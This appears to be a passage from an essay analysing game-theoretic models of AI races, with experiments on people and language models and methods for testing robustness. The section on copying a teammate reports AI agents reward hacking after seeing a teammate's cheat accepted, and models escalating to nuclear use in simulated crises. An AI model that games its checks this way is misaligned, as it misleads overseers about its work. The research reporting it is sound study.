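| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Work safely** | 1 | 0 |
| **Work unsafely** | 2s(1 − r) | s(1 − r) |

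Developers are better off if all work safely than if none do when r is above 1 − 1/s. Safe work is risk-dominant, so that imitation favours it, when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent, and they divide the possible races into three zones:

- **Compliance zone (risk above 78 per cent).** Safe work spreads without any regulation.
- **Dilemma zone (33 to 78 per cent).** Everyone would be better off working safely, but unsafe work spreads.
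- **Innovation zone (below 33 per cent).** Unsafe work spreads, and developers earn more on average than if they all worked safely.

If developers were assumed to play a Nash equilibrium, the dilemma zone would divide in two. Up to a risk of 67 per cent, working unsafely is the dominant strategy and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67 and 78 per cent, the race is a coordination game, so two developers that trusted each other could both work safely. Imitators don't reach this outcome because they copy whatever has done best against the rivals they happened to meet.

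Han and colleagues also add developers that play tit for tat, starting safely and then copying their rival's previous choice. This makes no difference when the prize is close, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round and copying the rival afterwards doesn't remove that lead.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

Han and colleagues find that regulating unsafe work in a short race raises average payoffs only in the dilemma zone. It has no effect in the compliance zone and lowers payoffs in the innovation zone. Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone until the compliance zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins the prize.

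If the prize is far away, the earnings from each round matter most and the advice can reverse. Suppose two companies share a market worth 4 in each round, safety costs 1, and inspectors catch unsafe work half the time, leaving that company with nothing for the round. With a 20 per cent risk of a setback, the model's formulas give these payoffs for the company in the row:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
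|---|---|---|
| **Work safely** | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| **Work unsafely** | 0.96 | 1.2 |

Working safely is each company's dominant strategy, but both would earn more if both worked unsafely. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which working safely counts as defecting, because a safe company takes the whole market whenever inspectors catch its rival working unsafely. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring in such cases.

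That conclusion depends on averaging payoffs over only the developers in the race. The zones in the short race stay the same if a setback also hurts rival developers, but the analysis leaves out harm to people outside the race. If a carelessly built AI model would mainly harm the public, a low risk to its developer is no reason to leave it unregulated.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by refusing to collaborate, but this also slows the punisher. Punishment reduces unsafe work in the dilemma zone even when the punisher loses as much speed as its target. In the innovation zone, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little stops unsafe work that would have made the developers better off. Rewards that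 speed up safe developers avoid this side effect but are usually less effective in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is known to be high.

Another option is to punish only developers that promise to work safely and then break the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that this leads to good outcomes throughout the short race. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) finds that punishing every unsafe developer over-regulates the innovation zone, and that punishing only broken promises avoids this.

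Imitation fits some decisions better than others. Companies can watch how rivals test and release their AI models and copy what seems to work, but no one has won the race to AGI yet, so there is no winner's strategy to copy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most existing game-theoretic models of this kind assume the winner takes everything, which need not hold if companies share profits or safety work.

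### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people to play a similar race online for money, and 340 finished. Each person played a company competing against one other company. A Safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds.

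Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could then lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe.

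Each round by itself is Deadlock, because Unsafe is better whatever the rival does and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. The whole race can be a different game. If both always play Safe, each expects 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. If both always play Unsafe and the maximum risk is r, each expects (1 − r)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − r). Mutual safety is therefore better when r is above about 13 per cent (1 − 59/68).

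The same formulas show which game each treatment was for players who stuck to one choice throughout. The last column gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | coordination | 56% |
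| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | coordination | 56% |

The race would have been a prisoner's dilemma only at a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the treatments fell in that range. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player should choose Safe if they are more than 68 per cent sure that the other player will. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, they need to be only 3 per cent sure. Yet people behaved almost identically in these two treatments, contrary to the prediction that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Their other preregistered prediction also failed, since people who took more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to play Unsafe.

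One reason may be that players could mix Safe and Unsafe choices across rounds. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that choice carries less than a 7 per cent chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any treatment once players can use conditional strategies. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, tit for tat is the only equilibrium among the four strategies they consider. A tit-for-tat player facing an Unsafe player stays half a step behind and never faces the risk of a setback.

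They added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two treatments. Unsafe play was significantly more common in the 10 per cent treatment, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. After adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments from the second round on were no longer significant.

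The best predictor of a person's choice was the rival's previous choice. A rival's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. The evidence for the "falling behind" in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further behind was associated with more Unsafe play, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated association was in the opposite direction. Both results come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han did after their registered predictions had failed.

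Imitation does not explain the data well either. When players strongly prefer to copy successful strategies, the model predicts Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 per cent in the three treatments. The version that fits best assumes very weak imitation. A player comparing strategies adopts one that earns 50 units more only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the player ignored payoffs. A model with such weak imitation can match nearly equal rates of Safe and Unsafe play without explaining much about why people chose as they did.

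### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models, with the same model playing both companies. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

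Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns, and people used all 11, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. It played Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is much closer to a textbook calculation than people's play was. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk level, while Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe 100 per cent of the time at the lowest risk and 54 per cent at the highest. The rival's previous choice was the most useful predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would choose, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's choices.

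Some of the gap between people and models may be due to their opponents. The people played strangers with varied habits, whereas each model played itself, so a cautious model always had a cautious opponent.

Instructions also affected the models much more than people's own attitudes to risk affected people. Among the five models in the main group that took this test, changing the assigned personality from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that uses such a model to simulate a competitor could therefore get almost any result by describing the competitor differently.

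In races of three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. With a risk-seeking personality, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues point out that a player who often chooses Unsafe is more likely to take the lead, so the effect of being ahead is hard to separate from the habits that put the player there. The same problem affects the human results on falling behind.

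### Copying a teammate and facing a deadline

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) provides more direct evidence of imitation. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Evolutionary models assume that players copy what succeeds, but in these experiments, rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. The agents may have taken the cheat as a sign of how the team behaved or as an idea they had not considered. In either case, a regulator could not rely on failed cheating to discourage others.

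In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which a known last round weakens the reasons for restraint. But the models' training data also includes a great deal of fiction and strategic writing about nuclear crises, so GPT-5.2 may have been imitating stories, where a deadline usually leads to a climax.

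Older models behaved differently again. Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested models that included GPT-4, released in 2023. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. In a game where players did best by taking turns getting their preferred outcome, it could predict that its partner would alternate but didn't act on the prediction. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. A player can therefore predict another player's move without making the best reply to it, although standard choice rules assume that players can do both.

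### The same payoffs in a different form

To test whether a language model responds to the game itself, a researcher can change only how the prompt presents it. Changing the units of the payoffs is the cleanest way, since it leaves the game unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20. They multiplied the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and used five languages.

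Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the payoffs, often in opposite directions in different models. Noisy choice alone would not predict this, because larger payoffs should make every model choose more accurately and therefore defect more. With penalties no larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the player to maximise its reward, so the differences between languages may come from the instructions.

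Stating payoffs as numbers can change what language models choose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) describes dilemmas as realistic stories, with or without stated payoffs. Across 14 models, adding the payoffs to prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken made equilibrium choices 7.7 percentage points more common and choices that were best for the group 10.6 points less common. When the prompt contained only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and no story, most models defected.

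Changing the story does not always have a large effect. In *public goods games*, players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote one as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94 per cent of its tokens with either wording, but the share of free riders among players based on OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 per cent with the new wording. The paper concludes that the story did not significantly alter the core behaviour, which seems right for Llama but seems to understate the change in o1-mini.

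The largest effects come from older models. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing*, described the same four games as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all from 2022 or 2023. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed these rates of cooperation from the published charts:

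| Game | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | LLaMa-2, business | LLaMa-2, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 99% | 3% | 91% |
| Chicken | 0% | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| Coordination game | 82% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Harmony game | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

GPT-3.5's cooperation rate changed less between the two stories, from 9 to 32 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it the better player, because it cooperated little in either story, even in the Harmony game, where cooperating is always best.

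People respond to such wording too. In an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, how often people cooperated in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

### Three explanations of a framing effect

A change of story can alter behaviour because a language model **values something other than the stated payoffs**. Suppose a player in the low-cost race adds a fraction w of its rival's payoff to its own. Against a restrained rival, holding back is then worth 6 + 6w and accelerating is worth 7 + 3w. If w is above one third, holding back is better and the race becomes a coordination game. A story about friends might raise w, or the player might value keeping faith with a friend for its own sake. In either case, the player has not made a mistake, because the modeller's payoffs leave out something it values.

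If this explanation is right, the player will still respond to the payoffs. Raising the payoff from accelerating alone should eventually make it accelerate, and the point at which it switches shows how much it cares about its rival. A simpler test is to remove the rival's move and have the player choose between 6 for each side and 7 for itself with 3 for the other. Removing the rival's move matters because a story can also change what a player expects its rival to do, and in a coordination game that expectation alone can justify cooperating.

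A second explanation is that the model **misreads the game**. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. It correctly recalled the rules of the race 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. Rewriting the race as different stories, and replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, changed its rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. The model also failed the comprehension test for that experiment, so the change is weak evidence about what it values.

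Comprehension tests need to cover the whole calculation, because a model can recite the rules without being able to use them. Researchers can also give the model the correct calculations and see whether the effect of the story shrinks. When Pham and colleagues showed Qwen what each choice would earn in the current round, its Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. They did not run these checks on the seven models they compared with people, so it is unclear how well those models understood the race.

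The third explanation is that the model **recalls a familiar game** and gives the usual answer. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model may have learned both that rational players defect and that friends cooperate. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests for recall by varying whether a well-known psychological effect is named and whether the example is familiar or new. It applies this design to choices between a sure option and a gamble, described as gains or as losses. When the effect was not named, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, almost always took the sure option and showed almost no framing effect.

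The effect appeared when the name was included, and it was larger for the new example than for the familiar one. This is evidence against the model having memorised the answer. The model may instead have learned the general result that such experiments are supposed to produce, or detected that it was being tested. According to the paper, its design can't separate these two possibilities.

For games, a similar test would keep the meaning of the story but replace the famous details and swap which label goes with which payoff. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also varies whether the prompt shows the history of play as a table or as a narrative. Together, the tests should give different results under each explanation:

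| Test | Values other things | Misreads the game | Recalls a familiar game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the correct calculations | effect of the story remains | effect shrinks | effect remains |
| Change the payoffs within one story | choices switch at a consistent point | choices change erratically | choices hardly change |
| Remove famous details and swap the labels | effect remains | effect may change in any direction | effect shrinks |

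GPT-4's results show why a researcher needs more than one of these tests. In the business story, it defected in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the Harmony game, so it probably wasn't misreading the games, at least in that story. Among friends, it cooperated almost every time in all four games, as it would if it cared a great deal about the other player or had just learned that friends cooperate. Raising the reward for betraying a friend would help distinguish these explanations, because GPT-4 would defect once the reward was large enough if it cared about its friend, but would keep cooperating if it had only learned that friends do.

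## How to test whether a conclusion survives a change of assumptions

A modeller can test a theoretical conclusion by changing an assumption and solving the game again, just as an experimenter can investigate why a language model cooperates by changing one feature of a game and watching what the model does. The weakest test is to change one number. Stronger tests change several numbers together, or change the players, the order of moves or the information they have. The most demanding test is to work out what would hold whatever the players believed.

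### Changing the numbers

In the low-cost race, both countries accelerate because the gain from accelerating, g, is 2 and the cost, c, is 1. The race becomes a coordination game only if c doubles, if the careful country's chance of coming first rises from 25 to above 37.5 per cent, or if the value of coming second rises from 2 to above 6. These are all large changes, so the conclusion seems robust.

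The conclusion looks less safe when several numbers change at once. Suppose c is 1.3, the careful country comes first 30 per cent of the time and coming second is worth 4. None of these changes would matter alone, but together they make mutual restraint an equilibrium, because g falls to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is below c.

A map of all the combinations avoids this problem. The RAND race needs only two axes, because it stops being a prisoner's dilemma at c = g and restraint becomes risk-dominant at c = 2g. Abraham and colleagues derive the first border but do not draw a map. Purely as an illustration, suppose g is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, and c, independently, anywhere from 0 to 6. The map is then a rectangle with an area of 24, and the three regions have areas of 8, 7 and 9. The last column shows what happens if c runs only from 0 to 3:

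| Region | Condition | Share if c runs to 6 | Share if c runs to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | c below g | 1/3 | 5/8 |
| Coordination game, racing risk-dominant | c between g and 2g | 7/24 | 3/16 |
| Coordination game, restraint risk-dominant | c above 2g | 3/8 | 3/16 |

A modeller could therefore conclude that most AI races are prisoner's dilemmas simply by leaving out costs above 3.

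The shares can change even if the ranges do not. Suppose the careful country's chance of coming first is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, and the prize for coming first anywhere from 0 to 8. Then g still runs from 0 to 4, but its average is 1 instead of 2, and the share of the first map that is a prisoner's dilemma falls from 1/3 to 1/6. The cost and the prize may also be linked, which Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. If c were always one and a half times g, every race would be a coordination game in which racing is risk-dominant.

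The shares are probabilities only if there is evidence for the ranges and for how likely each value is. The borders don't depend on such evidence, so the map is most useful for seeing how close an estimate is to a border.

### Changing the structure

Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium everywhere on this map, so no change to g or c within these ranges can remove it. Some changes to the structure can. The table shows what happens to the high-cost race, with g = 2 and c = 3, under changes discussed earlier:

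| Change | Is mutual restraint an equilibrium? | Is mutual acceleration an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| The second country to accelerate adds as much danger as the first | yes | no |
| Country 2 sees Country 1's choice first | yes | only if Country 1 believes an empty threat |
| Each country can cheaply sabotage the other | no | yes |
| Companies that bear a third of the cost make the choice | no | yes |

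Changing one assumption at a time, as Root does, shows which assumption matters, but it can miss interactions between changes. Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that later work could alter. Testing each one separately would take eleven new games, but testing every combination would take more than 2,000, so a modeller has to judge which combinations are worth testing.

One promising item on their list is to separate building AGI from using it. They note that the United States may be focusing more on frontier models and China more on spreading them through its economy. A country that is good at adopting technology might lose little by coming second, so its g would be small even if its rival's was large. The game would then no longer be the symmetric one in the table.

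### Slight changes in beliefs

Beliefs are harder to vary systematically, because each player has beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) studies how much these higher levels of belief matter, using a weaker standard than equilibrium called *rationalizability*. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other players, whose own actions are best replies to some belief, and so on. In the high-cost race, both holding back and accelerating are rationalizable.

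Their example uses the investment game, but a similar one works for the race. As in the electronic mail game, only Country 1 learns which situation the countries are in, and the machines exchange messages only if the cost is 3. This time, each message has a 60 per cent chance of getting lost, and at the start there is an even chance that the situation is something other than a cost of 3. The result depends on what that alternative is:

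- **The alternative is a cost of 1.** Accelerating is then dominant for Country 1, and by the same reasoning as before, both countries accelerate after any number of messages.
- **The alternative is that each accelerating country adds a separate danger of 5.** Holding back is then dominant. If Country 2 hears nothing, it thinks this alternative is the more likely one, so it holds back. If Country 1 has sent a message and received no confirmation, it is 71 per cent sure that its message got lost and that Country 2 is holding back. That is more than the two thirds it needs, so it holds back too, and the reasoning continues in the same way after any number of messages.

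If ten messages get through, each government in both cases knows that the cost is 3, knows that the other knows it, and so on for several more levels. An analyst who could ask about only the first few levels would get the same answers in both cases. Yet the only rational choice is to accelerate in the first case and to hold back in the second.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove a similar result for a very wide class of games. For any rationalizable action, a modeller can leave a player's beliefs almost unchanged up to any chosen level and alter the higher levels so that this action becomes the only rationalizable one. A rule for choosing between equilibria, such as picking the risk-dominant one, therefore can't give a prediction that survives every such change. The prediction for the low-cost race does survive small changes, because only acceleration is rationalizable there. *Robust Predictions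 in Infinite-Horizon Games* (2013), also by Weinstein and Yildiz, extends the problem to repeated games, where small changes in beliefs can turn almost any outcome that the usual theory allows into the only prediction.

The theorem assumes that each action would be dominant under some payoffs the players might consider possible. In the RAND model, no cost makes holding back dominant, so the second case needed a different kind of danger. If both governments had common knowledge that RAND's formulas were right, changes in beliefs could make acceleration the only rational choice, but not restraint. Penta (2013) argues that dropping every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs is unnecessarily demanding in many settings. That seems right for a model of two firms with published accounts, but governments have much less common knowledge about what AGI would do.

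### Which equilibria are robust

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, use a less demanding test. They call an equilibrium robust if there is an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour in every game whose payoffs are almost always the same as the original's. The ten-message example would not count as a small change under this test, because it began with an even chance of quite different payoffs.

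In almost every game with two players and two actions, exactly one equilibrium passes. Kajii and Morris show that if the game has two equilibria without random choices, the robust one is the risk-dominant one. For each equilibrium, the modeller can work out how sure each player must be that the other will play its part before playing its own, and add the two figures together. A total below 1 guarantees robustness. In the high-cost race, each country will accelerate if it is at least one-third sure that its rival will. The total is therefore 2/3 for mutual acceleration, which is robust, and 4/3 for mutual restraint, which is not. If the cost is 5, the total for restraint falls to 0.8, and restraint becomes the robust equilibrium.

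In the high-cost race, a very small doubt can rule out restraint, but no correspondingly small doubt can rule out racing. Suppose the cost is 99 per cent likely to be 3 and 1 per cent likely to be 1, and one message in a hundred gets lost. If Country 2 receives no message, it puts the chance that the cost is 1 at about even, so it accelerates. The familiar reasoning then rules out restraint after any number of messages.

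The condition that guarantees robustness is harder to meet with more players. In a race between five identical countries, each would have to be willing to hold back even if it were only 20 per cent sure that all the others would. Kajii and Morris construct a three-player game whose only equilibrium fails the test, so having a single equilibrium does not guarantee robustness.

Kajii and Morris (2020), in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, a survey that they first circulated in 1997, compare several such tests. Mutual restraint in the high-cost race passes if the payoffs are not only almost certain but also close to common knowledge. The answer for that race therefore depends on what the modeller is entitled to assume:

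| What the modeller can assume | What survives when the cost is 3 |
|---|---|
| Players' beliefs match the model up to some level, but perhaps not above it | neither outcome as a firm prediction |
| The payoffs are almost certainly right | mutual acceleration |
| The payoffs are almost certainly right, and this is close to common knowledge | both outcomes, as equilibria |

### Predictions that hold whatever the players know

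A modeller who can't find out what the players know can look for limits on their behaviour that hold whatever they know. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, imagine a mediator who knows the true situation and privately advises each player what to do. If every player would choose to follow the advice, the resulting pattern of behaviour is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. These patterns are exactly the ones that could arise in equilibrium under some arrangement of private and public information.

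For example, suppose the cost of acceleration has a 75 per cent chance of being 1 and a 25 per cent chance of being 3. If the governments learn nothing more, they treat the cost as 1.5 and both accelerate. If both learn the true cost, they can both hold back only when it is 3.

A less accurate source of information can do better. Suppose both governments hear an alarm whenever the cost is 3 and also in a third of the cases when it is 1. Half of the alarms are then false, so the average cost after an alarm is 2, just high enough for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium. The governments can now hold back after every alarm, which is half the time.

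No other arrangement can do better. If its rival holds back, a country loses 1 by holding back instead of accelerating when the cost is 1, and gains 1 when the cost is 3. It will therefore follow advice to hold back only if mutual restraint coincides with the high cost at least as often as with the low one. Since the high cost occurs a quarter of the time, both countries can hold back at most half the time. This limit holds whatever the governments know, provided they start from the same probabilities.

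Bergemann and Morris show that considering every arrangement of information can overturn an established result. Earlier work found that firms unsure about demand for their products should never share information with each other. When more kinds of information are allowed, the firms may do best to share some of it. Bergemann and Morris also show that, in the games they study, data on actions and circumstances can't establish whether a player does more or less of something when others do more of it, unless the analyst assumes something about what the players know. Arguments about AI races often assume that acceleration by one country encourages acceleration by the other.

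### Estimating payoffs by simulation

*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* uses simulation to estimate some of the numbers a modeller would otherwise choose. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes more than twenty years of such work on auctions, markets, recreational games and computer security. A researcher programs a simulator, picks some strategies, runs them against each other many times and puts the average payoffs in a table. The researcher then solves that game and looks for new strategies that would do better against the solution. These are added to the table, and the process repeats. One such study helped explain why trading programs in a 2003 tournament cut their prices ruinously.

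The method can handle rules and histories that would be too complicated for a payoff table. It also measures how far a set of choices is from equilibrium. This measure, called *regret*, is the most that any player could gain by switching alone. In the high-cost race, mutual restraint has a regret of 0 when the two paths are the only options. Adding the option of cheap sabotage raises its regret to 1.5, because a country could get 7.5 instead of 6. Similarly, an equilibrium among the strategies in a simulation may disappear when someone thinks of a new strategy.

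Sampling error can also change the game. Suppose a simulation of the low-cost race estimates that a country facing a restrained rival gets 6 by holding back and 7 by accelerating. If each estimate could be off by 0.6, the true payoffs might be 6.6 and 6.4, and the race would be a coordination game. More runs would reduce this error but not errors in the simulator, which is still a model, as Wellman and colleagues stress. No data exist on what happens when a country rushes to build AGI, so a simulator of the race would have to assume the disputed cost.

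Wellman and colleagues also expect large AI models to provide a new way to construct games. If language models play the governments, though, the estimated payoffs may depend on how the prompts are worded.

### What unrealistic models can teach

Except where the simulation method uses data, these tests only compare models with each other. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that such comparisons can still support a conclusion, because if several models simplify the world in different ways and lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

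Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend this practice in economics by distinguishing three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the causes that interest the modeller. Galilean assumptions leave out other causes, and tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. In the RAND model, the claim that haste endangers both countries is substantial, the absence of a third country is Galilean, and the restriction to two speeds is probably a tractability assumption. A result that depends on a tractability assumption is suspect, because the assumption may have no basis in reality.

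Kuorikoski and colleagues' main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry clusters in one region. It assumes that part of any shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg, so the model doesn't need a transport industry. Later economists replaced this assumption with ordinary transport costs and also changed the formula for consumers' preferences. Industry still clustered when transport was cheap, large-scale production was efficient and firms had strong market power. Kuorikoski and colleagues take this as a reason to be more confident that those conditions, rather than the melting assumption, produce the result.

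Robert Sugden objected in *Credible Worlds* (2000) that comparing models with each other can't justify an inference from models to the real economy. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that a model helps people reason from assumptions to conclusions, and that robustness tests check whether that reasoning is reliable. Someone who already trusts the substantial assumptions has more reason to trust the conclusion after learning that it doesn't depend on the other assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that testing robustness is not the same as testing a model against data.

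A second objection is that variants of a model are seldom independent. If five models each had an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all five were wrong would be about 0.2 per cent. But if all five share an assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and their conclusion is wrong whenever that assumption is false, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 20 per cent. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that the kind of independence the 2010 defence relies on is unattainable. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) conclude in *Buyer beware* that robustness analysis is better for discovery than for confirmation.

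For models of AI races, the critics seem to have the stronger case. Most of these models assume that coming first is worth much more than coming second, and no one has been able to test that assumption for AGI. Agreement among the models is therefore weak evidence about a real race.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (1988) that game theory usually takes the players' preferences as given, although explaining where those preferences come from may be the most important part of explaining what states do. An AI race could change what governments want. Suppose the high-cost race begins with a prize of 8 for coming first, but several years of hostility raise it to 14. Then g rises from 2 to 3.5, above the cost of 3, and the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The original table would not show that this could happen. A modeller could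 let the prize grow with each round of racing, but would still have to assume how fast it grows.

The best reply to these critics is that a model can be useful without confirming anything, because it can show which assumption produces a conclusion. The RAND model makes the seemingly minor assumption that a second reckless country adds no danger. If the second country instead adds as much danger as the first, the high-cost race no longer depends on trust, so it is worth asking security experts how much danger a second careless project would add. Variants of the off-switch game similarly showed how much its conclusion depends on whether the human's refusals match the actions that would cause harm.

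*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also relaxes its model's assumptions to see which ones change the game. Its author used AI models to work through many variations, so tests like these no longer take much labour. They still need checking, and the author checked the mathematics but not the code for the interactive charts.

### A checklist for any published game about AI

1. What condition does the conclusion depend on? In the RAND race, it is whether c is above or below g. If the paper doesn't state one, try changing the payoffs until the conclusion reverses.
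2. How far would the numbers have to move to cross that line, separately and together? If the paper reports a share of cases, look for the evidence behind its ranges.
3. Who is affected but has no choice to make? Companies, smaller countries and the AI itself are the usual candidates.
4. Which obvious options are missing, such as theft, sabotage, delay or not building the system at all?
5. Who sees what before choosing, and would the conclusion hold if each player were slightly unsure of what the other believed?
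6. If the game has several equilibria, why does the paper expect one of them? Evidence about how these players choose is a better reason than a general rule.
7. Could playing the game change what the players want?
8. If other models agree, which untested assumptions do they share?
9. What could someone observe that would count against the model? Continued racing, for example, fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game.
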